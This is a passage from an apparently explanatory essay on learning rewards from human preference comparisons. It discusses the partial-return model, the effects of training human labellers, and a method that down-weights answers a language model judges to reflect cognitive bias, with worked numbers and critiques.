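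Training people to judge by partial return produced the opposite mismatch. Agreement rose from 54% to 76%, yet the learned rewards were worse than those from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the choice of clips. If two clips both last three steps, adding 2 points to the reward for every step adds 6 points to each clip and leaves the difference unchanged. The answers would therefore be the same whether each step lost 1 point or earned 1 point, but if each step earned a point, the van would do best by never arriving.

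Comparing clips of different lengths solves this problem. When the researchers added 50 pairs in which one clip reached the destination early, and calculated the answers from the true scoring, partial return worked better for all three groups. Even people who follow the assumed rule closely can't make up for queries that leave the reward undetermined.

These results support the researchers' reply within the game, where everyone had learned the same scoring before the experiment began. They don't show that training would leave a designer's own goals unchanged. She could learn to apply the trainer's priorities instead of hers. Suppose a taught rule agrees with her preferences on 80% of pairs. Before training, she answers by her own standards and makes mistakes 10% of the time. Afterwards, she follows the rule and misapplies it 5% of the time.

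| | Answers that match the rule | Answers that are right by her own standards |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74% | 90% |
| After training | 95% | 77% |

The training would look like a success by any measure of consistency. Teaching the rule on a separate task, as in the spaceship study, reduces this risk because the trainer doesn't have to say what matters in the designer's own task. The designer herself should then judge the trained agent, ideally by comparing it with an agent trained on her answers to a neutral question.

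### Lowering beta for suspect answers

A third possibility is to leave both the person and the question alone and give less weight to answers that look unreliable. A single beta fitted to all of someone's answers can't do this, because it treats her careful answers and her careless ones alike. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes a separate beta for each comparison:

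beta = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. θ is the value of D at which beta equals a half, and k sets how sharply beta falls as D rises. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, an answer with a D of 0.2 gets a beta of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two candidate rewards each favor a different option by 1 point. The first answer multiplies the odds of the reward that agrees with it by 2.6, while the second multiplies them by only 1.05 and so has almost no effect.

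D depends on the answer as well as the question, so someone who avoids a common mistake keeps her full weight. In a famous example, many people who read about Linda, a former student activist, judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The method would discount that answer but not the correct one.

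The evidence comes from constructed answers rather than labels collected from people. The researchers took two sets of questions designed to provoke biases and marked the biased response as preferred in three cases out of four. On the larger set, a language model chose the correct response 42.4% of the time before training, about 2% after training with a fixed beta, and 67.6% after training with the changing beta. When biased answers outnumbered correct ones by five to one, the model trained with the changing beta still chose correctly 53.5% of the time.

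The results depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 types of bias on which it was more than 85% accurate, the improvement over a fixed beta was more than 80 percentage points. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, there was almost no improvement. This is because, when a question has three biased answers for every correct one, the program learns the right preference only if the correct answer's beta is more than three times that of the biased ones. At the settings above, D values of 20% and 80% easily meet this condition, but 40% and 60% give betas of 0.73 and 0.27, which are too close together, so the program learns the wrong preference.

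This also makes it unclear where the improvement comes from. A judge that discounts every answer it considers biased is nearly choosing the answers itself. On the smaller set of questions, the judge could tell the biased response from the correct one 98% of the time, so training directly on its choices might have worked just as well. The paper's comparisons with fixed and random values of beta don't test this. The researchers also tuned θ and k on questions with known correct answers, which a reward designer doesn't have.

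The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide which of a person's preferences are real. It responds that the method applies only where psychologists have long documented irrational choices. That is reasonable for the question about Linda, which has a right answer. But when Alice prefers a slower robot that stays further from people, a judge might attribute this to an exaggerated fear of accidents when she actually cares more about safety than the judge expects. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to collect real answers, let people reconsider them at leisure, and check whether the answers they changed were the ones with a low beta.
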